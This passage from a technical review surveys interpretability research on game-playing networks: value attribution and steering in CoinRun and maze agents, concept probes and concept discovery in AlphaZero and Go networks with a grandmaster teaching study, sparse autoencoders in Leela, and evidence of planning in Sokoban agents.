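Moving the coin shows that the policy isn't aiming for it, but doesn't show what the network detects on the screen. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) analyzed a CoinRun network they had trained for about 2 billion steps with the coin in its usual place. They began with the network's value estimate, which in this game is roughly the probability of reaching the coin, discounted for delay.

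Their method, integrated gradients, divides that estimate among the activations of a hidden layer. If $a$ is the list of activations and $F(a)$ is the value that the rest of the network calculates from them, the contributions are

$$\text{contributions} = a \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha a)\, d\alpha$$

The calculation raises all the activations together from zero to their real levels and adds up each one's effect on the value. The contributions sum to $F(a) - F(0)$. Suppose the value is 0.5 when all activations are zero, and each unit of a coin detector adds 0.1 while each unit of a buzzsaw detector subtracts 0.2. If the coin detector is at three units and the buzzsaw detector is at one, their contributions are +0.3 and −0.2, and the value is 0.6.

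The researchers then grouped activations that tended to contribute together and looked at which parts of the screen activated each group. The groups matched recognisable objects. Coins usually raised the value estimate, while buzzsaws and enemies lowered it. The method also explained some errors in the estimate. It once jumped from 95% to 98% because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background looked like a coin, and once fell from 94% to 85% because the network detected its own crouching character as a buzzsaw.

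To check that these groups did what they seemed to do, the researchers edited the network's weights. If $v$ is the pattern of activation for buzzsaws, the matrix

$$P = I - \frac{vv^\top}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

removes that pattern and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. They built this matrix into the next layer, so that later layers no longer received the buzzsaw signal. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 levels that each network failed, by cause.

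| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw signal removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy signal removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with buzzsaws invisible | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Removing the buzzsaw signal made collisions with buzzsaws 34 times as common and left other failures almost unchanged. This is strong evidence that the policy, and not only the value estimate, uses the signal to avoid buzzsaws. The network also has other ways of detecting them. The edit produced only about 39% of the extra collisions that making buzzsaws invisible caused, and further edits couldn't raise that share much above 50% without damaging other skills.

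The evidence about coins is weaker. Hilton and colleagues point out that a coin and a long wall appear together at the end of every level. If seeing them together should raise the value by 2 percentage points, the network could add 1 for each object, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. A positive contribution from the coin therefore doesn't show that the coin is the goal. In a different network, from Langosco and colleagues, separating the two objects showed that the coin hardly affected the value.

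The method also needs varied training. Hilton and colleagues trained further networks on between 100 and 100,000 levels, and two researchers judged how many of each network's features made sense. On average, 20% of features made sense in networks trained on 100 levels, compared with 84% in those trained on 100,000. These judgements were subjective, and the researchers consider them illustrative. With only 100 levels, the value estimate rose smoothly during a level and depended on irrelevant background objects, as if the network had memorised how long each level takes.

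### Finding the cheese inside a maze network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied a network whose goal was harder to identify. Langosco and colleagues had trained it to find cheese in mazes, always placing the cheese in the 5-by-5 area at the top right. When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner instead.

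Mini and colleagues collected 5,239 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner separate at a square they call the decision square. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model predicted the network's choice 82.4% of the time using three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the distance from the decision square to the cheese, measured both in a straight line and in steps. The network was more likely to go for the cheese when these distances were short, so its choice depends partly on the layout of the maze.

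The researchers next looked for where the network represents the cheese. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to the maze. They moved the cheese while watching these grids and found 11 channels that were active where the cheese was. They then replaced the activations of those 11 channels with ones from another maze. If the channels represent only the position of the cheese, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was in different places, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

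A broader test gave a weaker result. Averaged over all open squares in 30 mazes, replacing the 11 channels with those from another maze changed action probabilities by 1.26% when that maze's cheese was in a random place and by 0.88% when it was in the same place. For 11 randomly chosen channels, the changes were 0.54% and 0.60%. The original 11 channels respond to the cheese's position, but most of the effect remains when that position stays the same, so they must also carry other information. The average may understate their importance, since the cheese may matter at only a few squares.

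Mini and colleagues also steered the network by setting a single activation in one of these channels to +5.5. The layer has 32,768 activations, and they left the weights unchanged. The network then often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

To measure how well this works, they removed the cheese, chose a target square and took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves that lead straight there. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average was 0.647 with one edited activation and 0.695 with an edit in all 11 channels. If every move had the average probability, the chance of making ten in a row would be only 1.3% with one edit and 2.6% with all 11. Targets far from the usual route to the corner were harder to reach. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must also detect cheese in ways that the 11 channels don't cover.

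In another method, the researchers recorded the whole layer's activations with and without cheese in the same maze and called the difference the "cheese vector". Subtracting it while the network ran made the network much less likely to head for the cheese. They made a similar vector for the corner by opening a path further into it, and adding this vector drew the network towards the corner. Applying both changes at once produced both effects.

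Subtracting the cheese vector seems to remove the information that there is cheese at a particular place, not the network's goal of reaching cheese. The result usually looked the same as hiding the cheese, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. Editing the single activation may likewise make the network respond as if there were cheese somewhere else, which would change where it goes but not its goal.

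### One goal or several habits

Langosco and colleagues offer a formal way to decide whether behaviour is goal-directed. They compare how well two kinds of explanation predict a path $\tau$. An "agent" explanation assumes that the path heads for some goal, with occasional errors. A "device" explanation assumes a fixed rule for reacting to what is directly ahead. If the two are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the path is goal-directed is

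$$p(\text{agent} \mid \tau) = \frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) + p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}$$

In a small grid world, paths that went efficiently to the wrong place had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, while paths that wandered until they met a memorised route had a probability of 0.07. The researchers generated these paths by rule, so the test shows that the definition can work but doesn't show that a CoinRun network has a goal. The answer for CoinRun also depends on which rules count as devices. For example, "keep moving right and jump over obstacles" is a simple reaction that would produce much of what the CoinRun agents do.

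Mini and colleagues conclude that the maze network has several goals that depend on context. It sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, but this isn't enough to establish their conclusion, because a single goal could also make the choice depend on the layout. That goal could give value to both places and subtract something for distance, much as a person might go to a better shop only if it isn't too far away.

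The two readings make different predictions when the distance in steps and the straight-line distance disagree. If the network weighs the reward against the time needed to reach it, only the number of steps should matter, because walls make the straight line irrelevant. If cheese that looks close triggers a habit of approaching it, the straight-line distance should matter too. In Mini and colleagues' data, it matters slightly: leaving out the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese lowers the model's accuracy from 82.4% to 81.7%. Across 13 networks trained with different cheese areas, a longer straight-line distance made the cheese less attractive in nine, had no effect in three and made it more attractive in one.

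Behavior in unfamiliar situations also helps distinguish a single consistent goal from separate habits. A policy with one goal should still make sensible choices there, whereas separate habits may interfere with each other. In some mazes the network reached neither the cheese nor the corner. The key-collecting agent of Langosco and colleagues sometimes spent the rest of a game trying to reach the keys displayed in its own inventory, while a chest remained unopened. In the steering experiments, subtracting the cheese vector weakened the pull of the cheese but adding it did nothing, and the corner vector worked only when added. If one adjustable number set how much the network valued each place, adding and subtracting should both have worked, unless the number was already at its limit.

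Several context-dependent habits therefore fit the evidence somewhat better than one goal, but "habit" understates what the network can do. It finds its way to the cheese through mazes it has never seen, which no fixed sequence of moves could achieve. Treating the cheese as a goal helps predict the network's route once it is heading there, but the layout of the maze is a better predictor of whether it will head there at all.

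## Human and non-human concepts in chess and Go networks

Researchers knew what to look for inside the networks that detect coins, buzzsaws and cheese, because those objects have names. Knowing what to look for in a chess network is harder, because self-play training contains no human terms such as "fork" or "king safety" and doesn't reward the network for sharing human categories. The network may still have learned the ideas people use, or ideas that people have no words for.

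### What a linear probe can show

A linear probe predicts a fact about the position from a weighted sum of a layer's activations $z$:

$$g(z) = w^\top z + b$$

A researcher takes positions where a program can calculate the right answer, fits the weights $w$ and constant $b$ to some of them, and tests the probe on the rest. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether White can capture Black's queen, the function $1/(1+e^{-g})$ turns the sum $g$ into a probability. With weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −1, activations of 2 and 1 give a sum of 2 and a probability of 0.88.

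Researchers keep probes this simple because a more powerful one could work out the answer from the piece positions, whatever the network had learned. But a linear probe can miss information that is present in the activations. Suppose one activation is 1 when White's bishop stands on a light square and 0 otherwise, and another does the same for Black's bishop. Together they determine whether the bishops stand on the same colour, but no weighted sum of the two can separate same from different. The sums for (1,1) and (0,0) have the same total as the sums for (1,0) and (0,1), so the first two sums can't both be higher than the other two.

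A probe may detect information that the network doesn't use, or a feature that often occurs with the concept but isn't the concept itself. If most of the mate threats in the probe's examples involve a queen beside the king, the probe may detect nearby queens instead of mate threats and still do well on new positions from the same source. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, cite earlier work by Ramaswamy and others in which the choice of examples led to inconsistent conclusions.

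### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human concepts in a 20-layer AlphaZero network with 16,384 activations per layer. They took positions from 100,000 archived chess games and used programs to calculate the value of each concept. Some concepts came from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, which scores features such as mobility and king safety. The researchers wrote another 116, including forks, pins and details of pawn structure. They then trained a separate probe for every concept at every layer, at many points in a million-step training run.

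For concepts with a numerical value $c$, they measured accuracy on new positions with

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_m \left(c_m - g_m\right)^2}{\sum_m \left(c_m - \bar{c}\right)^2}$$

A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always predicts the average $\bar{c}$ scores 0. As controls, the researchers trained probes on the raw board and on random numbers in place of a concept.

| Concept | Where probes could read it in the trained network |
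|---|---|
| Stockfish's overall score | $r^2$ above 0.75 after 10 layers |
| Check, capture of the opponent's queen | Accuracy rises over the early layers |
| Opponent threatens mate in one | Accuracy rises through the whole network |
| Stockfish's scores for threats, material and material imbalance | Accuracy peaks in an early layer, then falls |
| Several details of pawn structure | Poor accuracy in every layer |

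Most of this knowledge appeared in a short period of training. Probes predicted Stockfish's overall score poorly until about 16,000 training steps and stopped improving at about 128,000. Many other concepts became readable from around 32,000 steps. A second training run gave similar results. The journal version, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, suggests there was a critical period of rapid learning.

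The falling accuracy in later layers has two possible explanations. The network may use the information for a later calculation and then discard it, or it may keep the information in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

Some of the probes' errors apparently reflected a real difference between AlphaZero and Stockfish. The researchers picked out the positions where the predicted overall score differed most from Stockfish's. In all 12 where the prediction was more favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore such captures because Stockfish's search follows exchanges of pieces, whereas AlphaZero's network benefits more from accounting for them.

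McGrath and colleagues also predicted the value head's output from the concept values alone, to connect the concepts with the network's judgement. Material began to predict the output at about 16,000 training steps, while king safety, threats and mobility began to do so at about 32,000. When they used only piece counts, the weights for pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens settled close to the values taught to beginners.

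Before seeing these results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, reached similar conclusions by watching games between versions of the network from different stages of training. He thought the network at 32,000 steps beat the one at 16,000 because it assessed material better, and the one at 64,000 beat the one at 32,000 mainly because it could assess king safety. He also thought tactical skill came before positional skill, but the evidence for this is thin. On the Elo scale, the standard measure of chess strength, the network at 64,000 steps was 365 points stronger than the one at 32,000 from tactical openings and 343 points stronger from quiet ones.

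Kramnik's agreement makes it less likely that the concepts are artefacts of probing, but none of these tests shows that a concept causes a move. Testing this by changing the position is awkward because removing one concept can add another. For example, if a white rook attacks Black's queen, which stands in front of its own king, moving the queen off that line stops the capture but exposes the king to check. Overwriting the network's activations avoids this problem, but it may produce combinations of values that never occur in play.

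### AlphaZero's openings and human history

McGrath and colleagues compared how AlphaZero's first moves changed during training with how human players' first moves changed over five centuries of recorded games. They measured the variety of moves by entropy. An entropy of $H$ bits represents as much uncertainty as a choice among $2^H$ equally likely moves.

| First moves by White | Entropy in bits | Equally likely moves |
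|---|---|---|
| Human games, 1400 to 1800 | 0.33 | 1.3 |
| Top human games, end of the 20th century | 1.87 | 3.7 |
| AlphaZero before training | 4.32 | 20 |
| AlphaZero after a million steps (three runs) | 2.76, 2.81, 3.02 | 6.8, 7.0, 8.1 |

Early human chess players nearly always opened by moving the king's pawn two squares, and later players gradually added alternatives. AlphaZero instead started with all 20 legal first moves and discarded most of them. Between about 25,000 and 60,000 training steps, the probabilities it gave to moves shifted rapidly towards standard openings.

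The trends run in opposite directions partly because of where they start, since an untrained network gives every move a similar probability and the first recorded players already had habits. The levels aren't comparable either. The human figures describe moves that many people played (only 135 games for the earliest period), while AlphaZero's describe the raw move probabilities of one network trained on games with added randomness.

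Separate training runs of AlphaZero came to prefer different replies to the Ruy Lopez, a chess opening. Black can answer White's third move with a knight move, known as the Berlin defence, or with the more traditional pawn move to a6. Two of four runs gave the Berlin probabilities of 93% and 89%, and the other two gave the pawn move 89% and 86%. In chess theory there is no major difference between the replies, so the preference looks arbitrary, which can happen when action values are nearly equal. With only the 93% run to go on, a reader could have mistaken this for evidence that AlphaZero rates the Berlin much higher than the pawn move.

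Human players took much longer to accept the Berlin Defence, which they considered slightly worse for Black until Kramnik championed it at the top level. The training runs that preferred it did so soon after learning the basics, and were not influenced by a long tradition of human play.

### Predicting the words in Go comments

A program can count pawns, but many Go terms have no exact definition, so Tomlin, He and Klein used players' comments as labels in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022). They collected 9,524 full-size games with 458,182 comments by volunteer reviewers, and trained linear probes to predict from a network's activations which of 30 Go terms each comment contained. They compared ELF OpenGo, which learned by self-play, with a network trained to imitate the moves in 228,000 recorded games.

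AUC measures a probe's accuracy as the probability that it gives a higher score to a random position whose comment contains a given word than to one whose comment doesn't. Random guessing gives 0.5. For the self-play network, the probe reached 0.91 for "pincer" (an attack on a stone approaching a corner), 0.86 for "ko" (a repeating capture), 0.73 for "eye" (an empty space surrounded by stones) and 0.58 for "force".

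The average over all terms was 0.70, compared with 0.98 for patterns that a program could find on the board, such as walls and ladders. The comments are an incomplete record of what is on the board, because reviewers often don't mention what both players can already see. Probes could detect the board patterns most easily in early layers and the commentators' terms most easily in later ones, which suggests that the terms describe something more abstract than local arrangements of stones.

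The Go terms were easier to predict than 60 ordinary control words, but the probe predicted some control words very well, scoring 0.89 for "opponents", higher than for most of the Go terms. A probe can also score well by recognising the stage of the game. "Fuseki" means the opening, and a nearly empty board is enough to predict it.

The probe scores for the two networks had a correlation of 0.97, so learning from recorded games made little difference to which terms the probes could predict. The self-play network scored slightly higher for most terms. Probes did worse on an untrained copy of the imitation network, so some of the information came from training. But probes can't show that a network uses "ko" or "eye" to choose a move.

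### Searching for concepts that have no name

A probe can find only concepts that someone has already defined or named, so Schut and colleagues started from AlphaZero's choices. The journal version of their work, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), defines a concept as a unit of knowledge and represents it as a list of weights $v$ on the activations of one layer.

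For each position, AlphaZero's tree search produces a line it prefers (a sequence of moves by both sides) and others it rejects. If the preferred line serves some idea, the activations along it should contain more of that idea than the activations along a rejected line. The search for $v$ is

$$\min_v \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^\top z_t^+ \ge v^\top z_t^- \quad \text{for all } t \le T$$

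Here $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ are the activations after $t$ moves of the preferred and the rejected line. The L1 norm $\lVert v \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and minimising it sets most of the weights to zero, which keeps irrelevant information out of the concept. If AlphaZero's plan is to prevent something, the inequality is reversed.

A list of zeros satisfies the formula as written, so a working version needs a margin. Suppose the layer has three activations, the preferred line must score at least 1 higher than the rejected line, and after one move the preferred line's activations exceed the rejected line's by (2, 0, 1). The smallest solution is $v$ = (0.5, 0, 0). If the differences after the next move are (−1, 0, 2), that solution fails, and the smallest that satisfies both conditions is (0.2, 0, 0.6).

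Many vectors will fit, because real layers have thousands of activations and a single line supplies few comparisons. Schut and colleagues narrowed the choice by adding rejected lines that branch off later in the same sequence. They also used only positions where the final AlphaZero and a version 75 Elo points weaker preferred different moves, so that any concept they found was probably learned late in training.

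To choose which layers to search, they ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and 17,184 from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network and compared the ranks of the resulting activations. The rank is the number of independent directions in which the activations vary.

| Layer | Human games | AlphaZero's games | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
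| 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 21 | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

AlphaZero's games had a rank about 5% higher than human games at layer 19, the last layer of the network's main body, and 3% higher at layer 23, in the policy head. Schut and colleagues searched these two layers. The difference is a reasonable guide to where to look but weak evidence of superhuman knowledge, because rank counts directions of variation rather than ideas, and AlphaZero may simply reach stranger positions. The similar ranks at the input make that explanation less likely but don't rule it out, because two sets of boards can vary in equally many directions and still contain very different arrangements of pieces.

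### Filtering the candidates

Most of the vectors could have applied only to the position they came from, so Schut and colleagues tested whether each could help another network learn. They looked for further positions where the same vector scored AlphaZero's preferred line above a rejected one, and called these the concept's prototypes. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. The test removed 97.6% of the concepts.

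The researchers then trained the student to bring its move probabilities closer to the final version's on some of the prototypes, and measured agreement on the others. After 50 passes through a small set, students reached a level that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of self-play. Students that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less.

Training on the prototypes also improved students' play in random positions more than training on random positions did. The prototypes may therefore be good teaching material in general, in which case the improvement doesn't show that each set teaches one particular concept.

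The novelty filter asked whether activations from human games or from AlphaZero's games could better reconstruct the vector. Let $u_i^h$ and $u_i^a$ be the main directions of variation in the two sets of games. The score is the difference between the two smallest reconstruction errors:

$$\min_\beta \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^k \beta_i u_i^h \Big\rVert^2 - \min_\gamma \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^k \gamma_i u_i^a \Big\rVert^2$$

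If human directions leave an error of 0.3 and AlphaZero's leave 0.2, the score is 0.1. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if the score was positive for every number of directions $k$ they tried. This removed 27.1% of the concepts left after the first filter, so about 17 of every 1,000 vectors passed both filters.

A grandmaster can understand an idea that is "novel" in this narrow sense, even if positions that call for it rarely arise in human games. The vectors also came from AlphaZero's own games, which may bias the comparison towards AlphaZero.

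### Rxh5 or Qc1

One prototype shows the kind of plan that passed the filters. White's queen and rooks point at the kingside, where Black's weakened king stands on f8. Most strong players would continue the attack by capturing with the rook on h5 (Rxh5). One of the grandmasters in the study chose this move, according to the 2023 preprint.

AlphaZero plays Qc1, retreating the queen to White's first rank to regroup the pieces on the other side of the board. The retreat relieves the pressure on Black's king, and the slow plan gives Black time to respond, but according to Schut and colleagues, it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

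In the search for a concept vector, the activations $z_t^+$ come from the line after Qc1, and $z_t^-$ come from a line that AlphaZero rejected. The vector represents a concept if it also scores preferred lines above rejected ones in other positions. The researchers describe this concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

That explanation uses only ordinary chess ideas. Players know that they can move an attack to the other wing, but they are surprised by abandoning a promising attack on the king to do it. Schut and colleagues suggest that people learn which ideas suit which positions and so don't consider some combinations, while AlphaZero developed its own associations.

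In another puzzle, a grandmaster placed a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first plays the bishop to g5, inviting Black to attack it by moving a pawn to h6, and then retreats to e3. In one continuation, White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. White then stands better if Black's pawn is on h6, but is lost if it is still on h7.

### The grandmaster study

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the concepts to four grandmasters. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a chess player's blog post about the study, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player received three or four concepts that no other player received, with about four puzzles per concept at each stage.

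In the first phase, the players chose moves and explained their thinking. In the second, they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations. In the third, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers had assigned the puzzles to the phases at random. The players never saw a name or a description of a concept.

| Player | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
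| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

Together the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and did worse on two. The journal version gives the average gain per concept as 0.85 puzzles, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error is too small to fit the published counts. Even the most uniform gains consistent with those counts give a standard error of about 0.32, so the 95% range for the average gain is roughly 0.2 to 1.5 puzzles. The improvement probably isn't pure chance, but its size is very uncertain.

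The players commented positively, calling ideas "clever" and "very nice" and describing some moves as "something new" or "not natural". One found a position "very complicated" and an idea "hard to spot" even after seeing the solution. The comments show that top players could follow the plans and found them unusual, but not whether the players had learned the concept that the vector represents.

The human study's lack of a control group matters more than its small number of players. The network experiment compared its students with a group trained on random positions, but no grandmaster studied random AlphaZero puzzles. The grandmasters' gain could therefore have come from learning to look for quiet, counterintuitive moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, although they think players of this level are less prone to it. They call the human study "preliminary" in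 their abstract.

Agreement with AlphaZero is also an imperfect measure of success. The researchers didn't filter the puzzles by value gap, so some may have had a second move that was nearly as good, and a player who chose it would have received no credit. They also marked a correct move as wrong if the player gave the wrong reasoning, which reduces the effect of lucky guesses but makes the scoring depend partly on judgement.

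*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* raises a different objection, that grandmasters may know an idea but miss the move because they calculate less well than AlphaZero. In the bishop puzzle, provoking a weakness is a familiar idea. The hard part is seeing that one pawn's position will decide whether a queen sacrifice works several moves later. If the objection is right, the grandmaster lacked AlphaZero's accuracy in calculation. Testing the players on positions where the idea works and on similar ones where it fails would help show whether they don't know the idea or miscalculate.

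The method can only find concepts that a weighted sum can represent. The concepts that survive filtering are therefore only a sample of what AlphaZero may have learned that people haven't, and the sample favours concepts that are easy to extract.

Strong players can understand many of AlphaZero's surprising plans once they see the moves. Describing the concept behind a set of plans is harder, and Schut and colleagues say it isn't clear exactly what their two main examples have in common. They link the concept to human ones, including White's control of space, but these related ideas don't define it.

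### Sparse autoencoders and later tests

No one seems to have repeated the grandmaster study. The closest thing to a replication is *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024), which extends the comparison of preferred and rejected lines to Leela Chess Zero. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers then examine what makes each entry, or feature, active. The contrastive version encourages features that differ between the better line and the worse one, so researchers can look for many planning concepts at once. The paper shows that the approach can be applied to another self-taught program, but it does not show that people can learn from the results.

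Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, went further with a Leela network by replacing its components with sparse approximations. For the parts that process each square separately, the replacement is

$$f = \text{Top-}K(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{y} = W_D f + b_D$$

The first step keeps only the $K$ strongest features of the input $x$, and the second uses them to approximate the original output. Three chess players rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how consistently each feature responded to one thing. The features averaged 4.15, while the network's individual neurons averaged 2.05.

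Lin and colleagues also wrote a rule for each of several selected features and checked it against the squares where the feature was active. Precision is the share of those squares that fit the rule, and recall is the share of all squares fitting the rule on which the feature was active. A feature for the player's own pawns scored 100% on both. A feature for squares where the opponent's queen threatens mate had a precision of 67% and a recall of 10%. For every 100 squares where it was active, 67 fitted the rule, but it was inactive on about 600 others that also fitted. The human description of such a feature is roughly right but much broader than what the feature detects.

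Unlike a probe, this method can directly test whether the network uses a feature. The researchers removed features and measured how the move probabilities changed. In one position, the network gave a probability of 28.8% to a queen move that delivers immediate checkmate and 35.8% to a pawn capture. They traced this error to features that gave too much weight to defensive duties connected with a pawn on g2. A tree search would find the checkmate at once. The explanation covers only one case, and the researchers call the mechanism a possible one, but a chess player would recognise its terms.

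In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a 270-million-parameter chess transformer that did not learn by self-play, so their results are only indirect evidence about networks that did. They could decode human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy from early layers, but with only 50 to 65% from deeper ones. They interpret this as a drift towards "alien representations". McGrath and colleagues found a similar decline for some concepts. In both cases, the information may still be there in a form the probe can't read.

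Lomasov and colleagues report that a transformer that plays standard chess at 2,750 Elo drops to near amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares. They also note that Schut and colleagues used only standard chess. Nobody has shown that AlphaZero's unnamed concepts would still help in games without its familiar openings.

*Playing Dumb* (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to Maia-2, a network trained on human games, and compared the features they learned with 93 labelled chess concepts. The paper made this comparison because an autoencoder can reconstruct a network's activations accurately even if its features don't correspond to anything in chess.

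### Describing moves without looking inside

Another approach is to look for words that fit the network's choices without examining its internals. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) asked language models, which are trained on human text, to explain why Stockfish prefers one move to another. Each explanation was a motif, written as a short program that checks whether a statement such as "Black has a pawn on d6" is true of a given position.

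A useful motif should be true after the better move and false after the worse one. Press and Golubev made the test harder by adding positions in which the better move was played but a later mistake lost the advantage. They scored each motif by its lowest accuracy across the three groups. The pawn on d6 separated the first two groups, but it was also there after the later mistake, so it didn't explain the advantage.

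When asked only for explanations, the models averaged between 0.03 and 0.17. The researchers' method first finds motifs that are more common in winning positions than in losing ones, then chooses those that fit the move. It raised the best average to 0.30, still below the average of about 0.35 that random answers would get under the same rule. Using the correct answers to choose the best motif from all eight models gave 0.66, so better motifs were available for many moves than the ones the method selected.

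Press and Golubev measure how well an idea separates good positions from bad ones, and say that it need not match the engine's internal reasoning. Even a motif with a perfect score may not be part of that reasoning. For example, a motif about a trapped bishop could be correct and useful to a student even if the engine never represented it.

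## Planning inside the network

Concepts such as king safety describe the current position, but strong players also work out future moves. AlphaZero-type programs do this with a tree search, while many other agents have no search and act directly on the network's output. Such an agent may calculate future moves inside the network, or it may only have learned many reactions to familiar patterns, and its play can look the same in both cases.

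### A definition that experiments can test

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They expected a planning agent to cope with new layouts, learn from relatively little data and do better with extra time to compute. These tests are easy to run, but an agent with a large enough collection of reactions might pass them without planning.

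A stricter definition looks at the network's activations. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, define a plan as a sequence of future actions. A network causally represents its plan if it meets two conditions. First, a simple model $m$, such as a linear probe, can read the action $a_k$ that the agent will take in a later situation $s_k$ from the activations $z_t$ it has now:

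$$a_k \approx m(z_t, s_k) \quad \text{for } k > t$$

Second, if an experimenter edits $z_t$ so that $m$ gives a different action, the agent's behaviour changes to match.

Without the second condition, a CoinRun agent that always runs right would count as planning, because anyone can predict that it will still be running right 20 steps later.

Taufeeque and colleagues use "search" only for a process that generates several possible plans, estimates how each would turn out and picks the best. This is more demanding than planning, so by these definitions a network can plan without searching.

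### A puzzle game with irreversible mistakes

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small warehouse and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull, so a push into a corner can make the level unsolvable. Guez and colleagues trained an agent on levels with four boxes on a 10-by-10 grid. Its network has a memory and runs the same layers several times before each action. If $i_t$ is the encoded board, $s_{t-1}$ is the memory from the previous step and $f$ is one run through the layers, three repeats give

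$$s_t = f(f(f(s_{t-1}, i_t), i_t), i_t)$$

The network has three layers and performs nine layers of computation in sequence for each action. Its designers did not give it a model of the game's rules or a procedure for simulating moves.

After a billion steps of training, the agent solved 99% of test levels. A large ResNet, a standard image-recognition design, solved 96%, so the agent's success rate alone is weak evidence that it plans.

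A more informative test gives the agent extra thinking time before it moves. The experimenter shows it the opening board several times and ignores the actions it chooses, so its memory updates but the board stays the same. In a replication by Taufeeque and colleagues, six such steps raised the success rate by 4.7%, with a larger gain on levels with longer solutions. On levels where placing the first box can block the others, the agent without extra time pushed that box onto a target about four steps too early.

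The agent sometimes gains this time without help, by walking in a circle before it makes an irreversible push. It loses 0.1 points with each step, but the plans that the researchers' probes read from the network changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times. When the researchers trained an agent with an extra "do nothing" action that carried a smaller penalty than a move, idle steps replaced some of the walking, and the total time spent in circles stayed the same. This suggests that the agent benefits from the delay, whatever route it takes. Comparing the boards before and after the circle wouldn't reveal this, because only the network's memory has changed.

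### Reading and rewriting the agent's plans

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a similar agent and looked inside its network for two facts about every square: the direction in which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each fact has five values, the four directions and "never". These values could be predicted with linear probes far better from the 32 activations at the square than from the board itself.

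The probes' predictions, drawn on the board, form connected routes from boxes to targets. Some routes grow forward from a box and others backward from a target. In one level, a direct route appeared first but turned out to be impossible, and a longer one replaced it. Over five thinking steps, the probes' predictions of the agent's later behaviour became more accurate, as one would expect if the network was still improving its plan.

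To test whether the plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. If $g_{x,y}$ is the set of activations at a square and $w_k$ is the probe's list of weights for answer $k$, the edit is

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

The researchers added the trained probes' weights for "never" along the short route, and their weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The edit counted as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used weights from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size.

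| Layer edited | Agent takes the long route | Same, control | Box takes the long route | Same, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The control edits, which used untrained probes, worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely between probes. The evidence for box routes is therefore much stronger in layer 3 than in layer 1.

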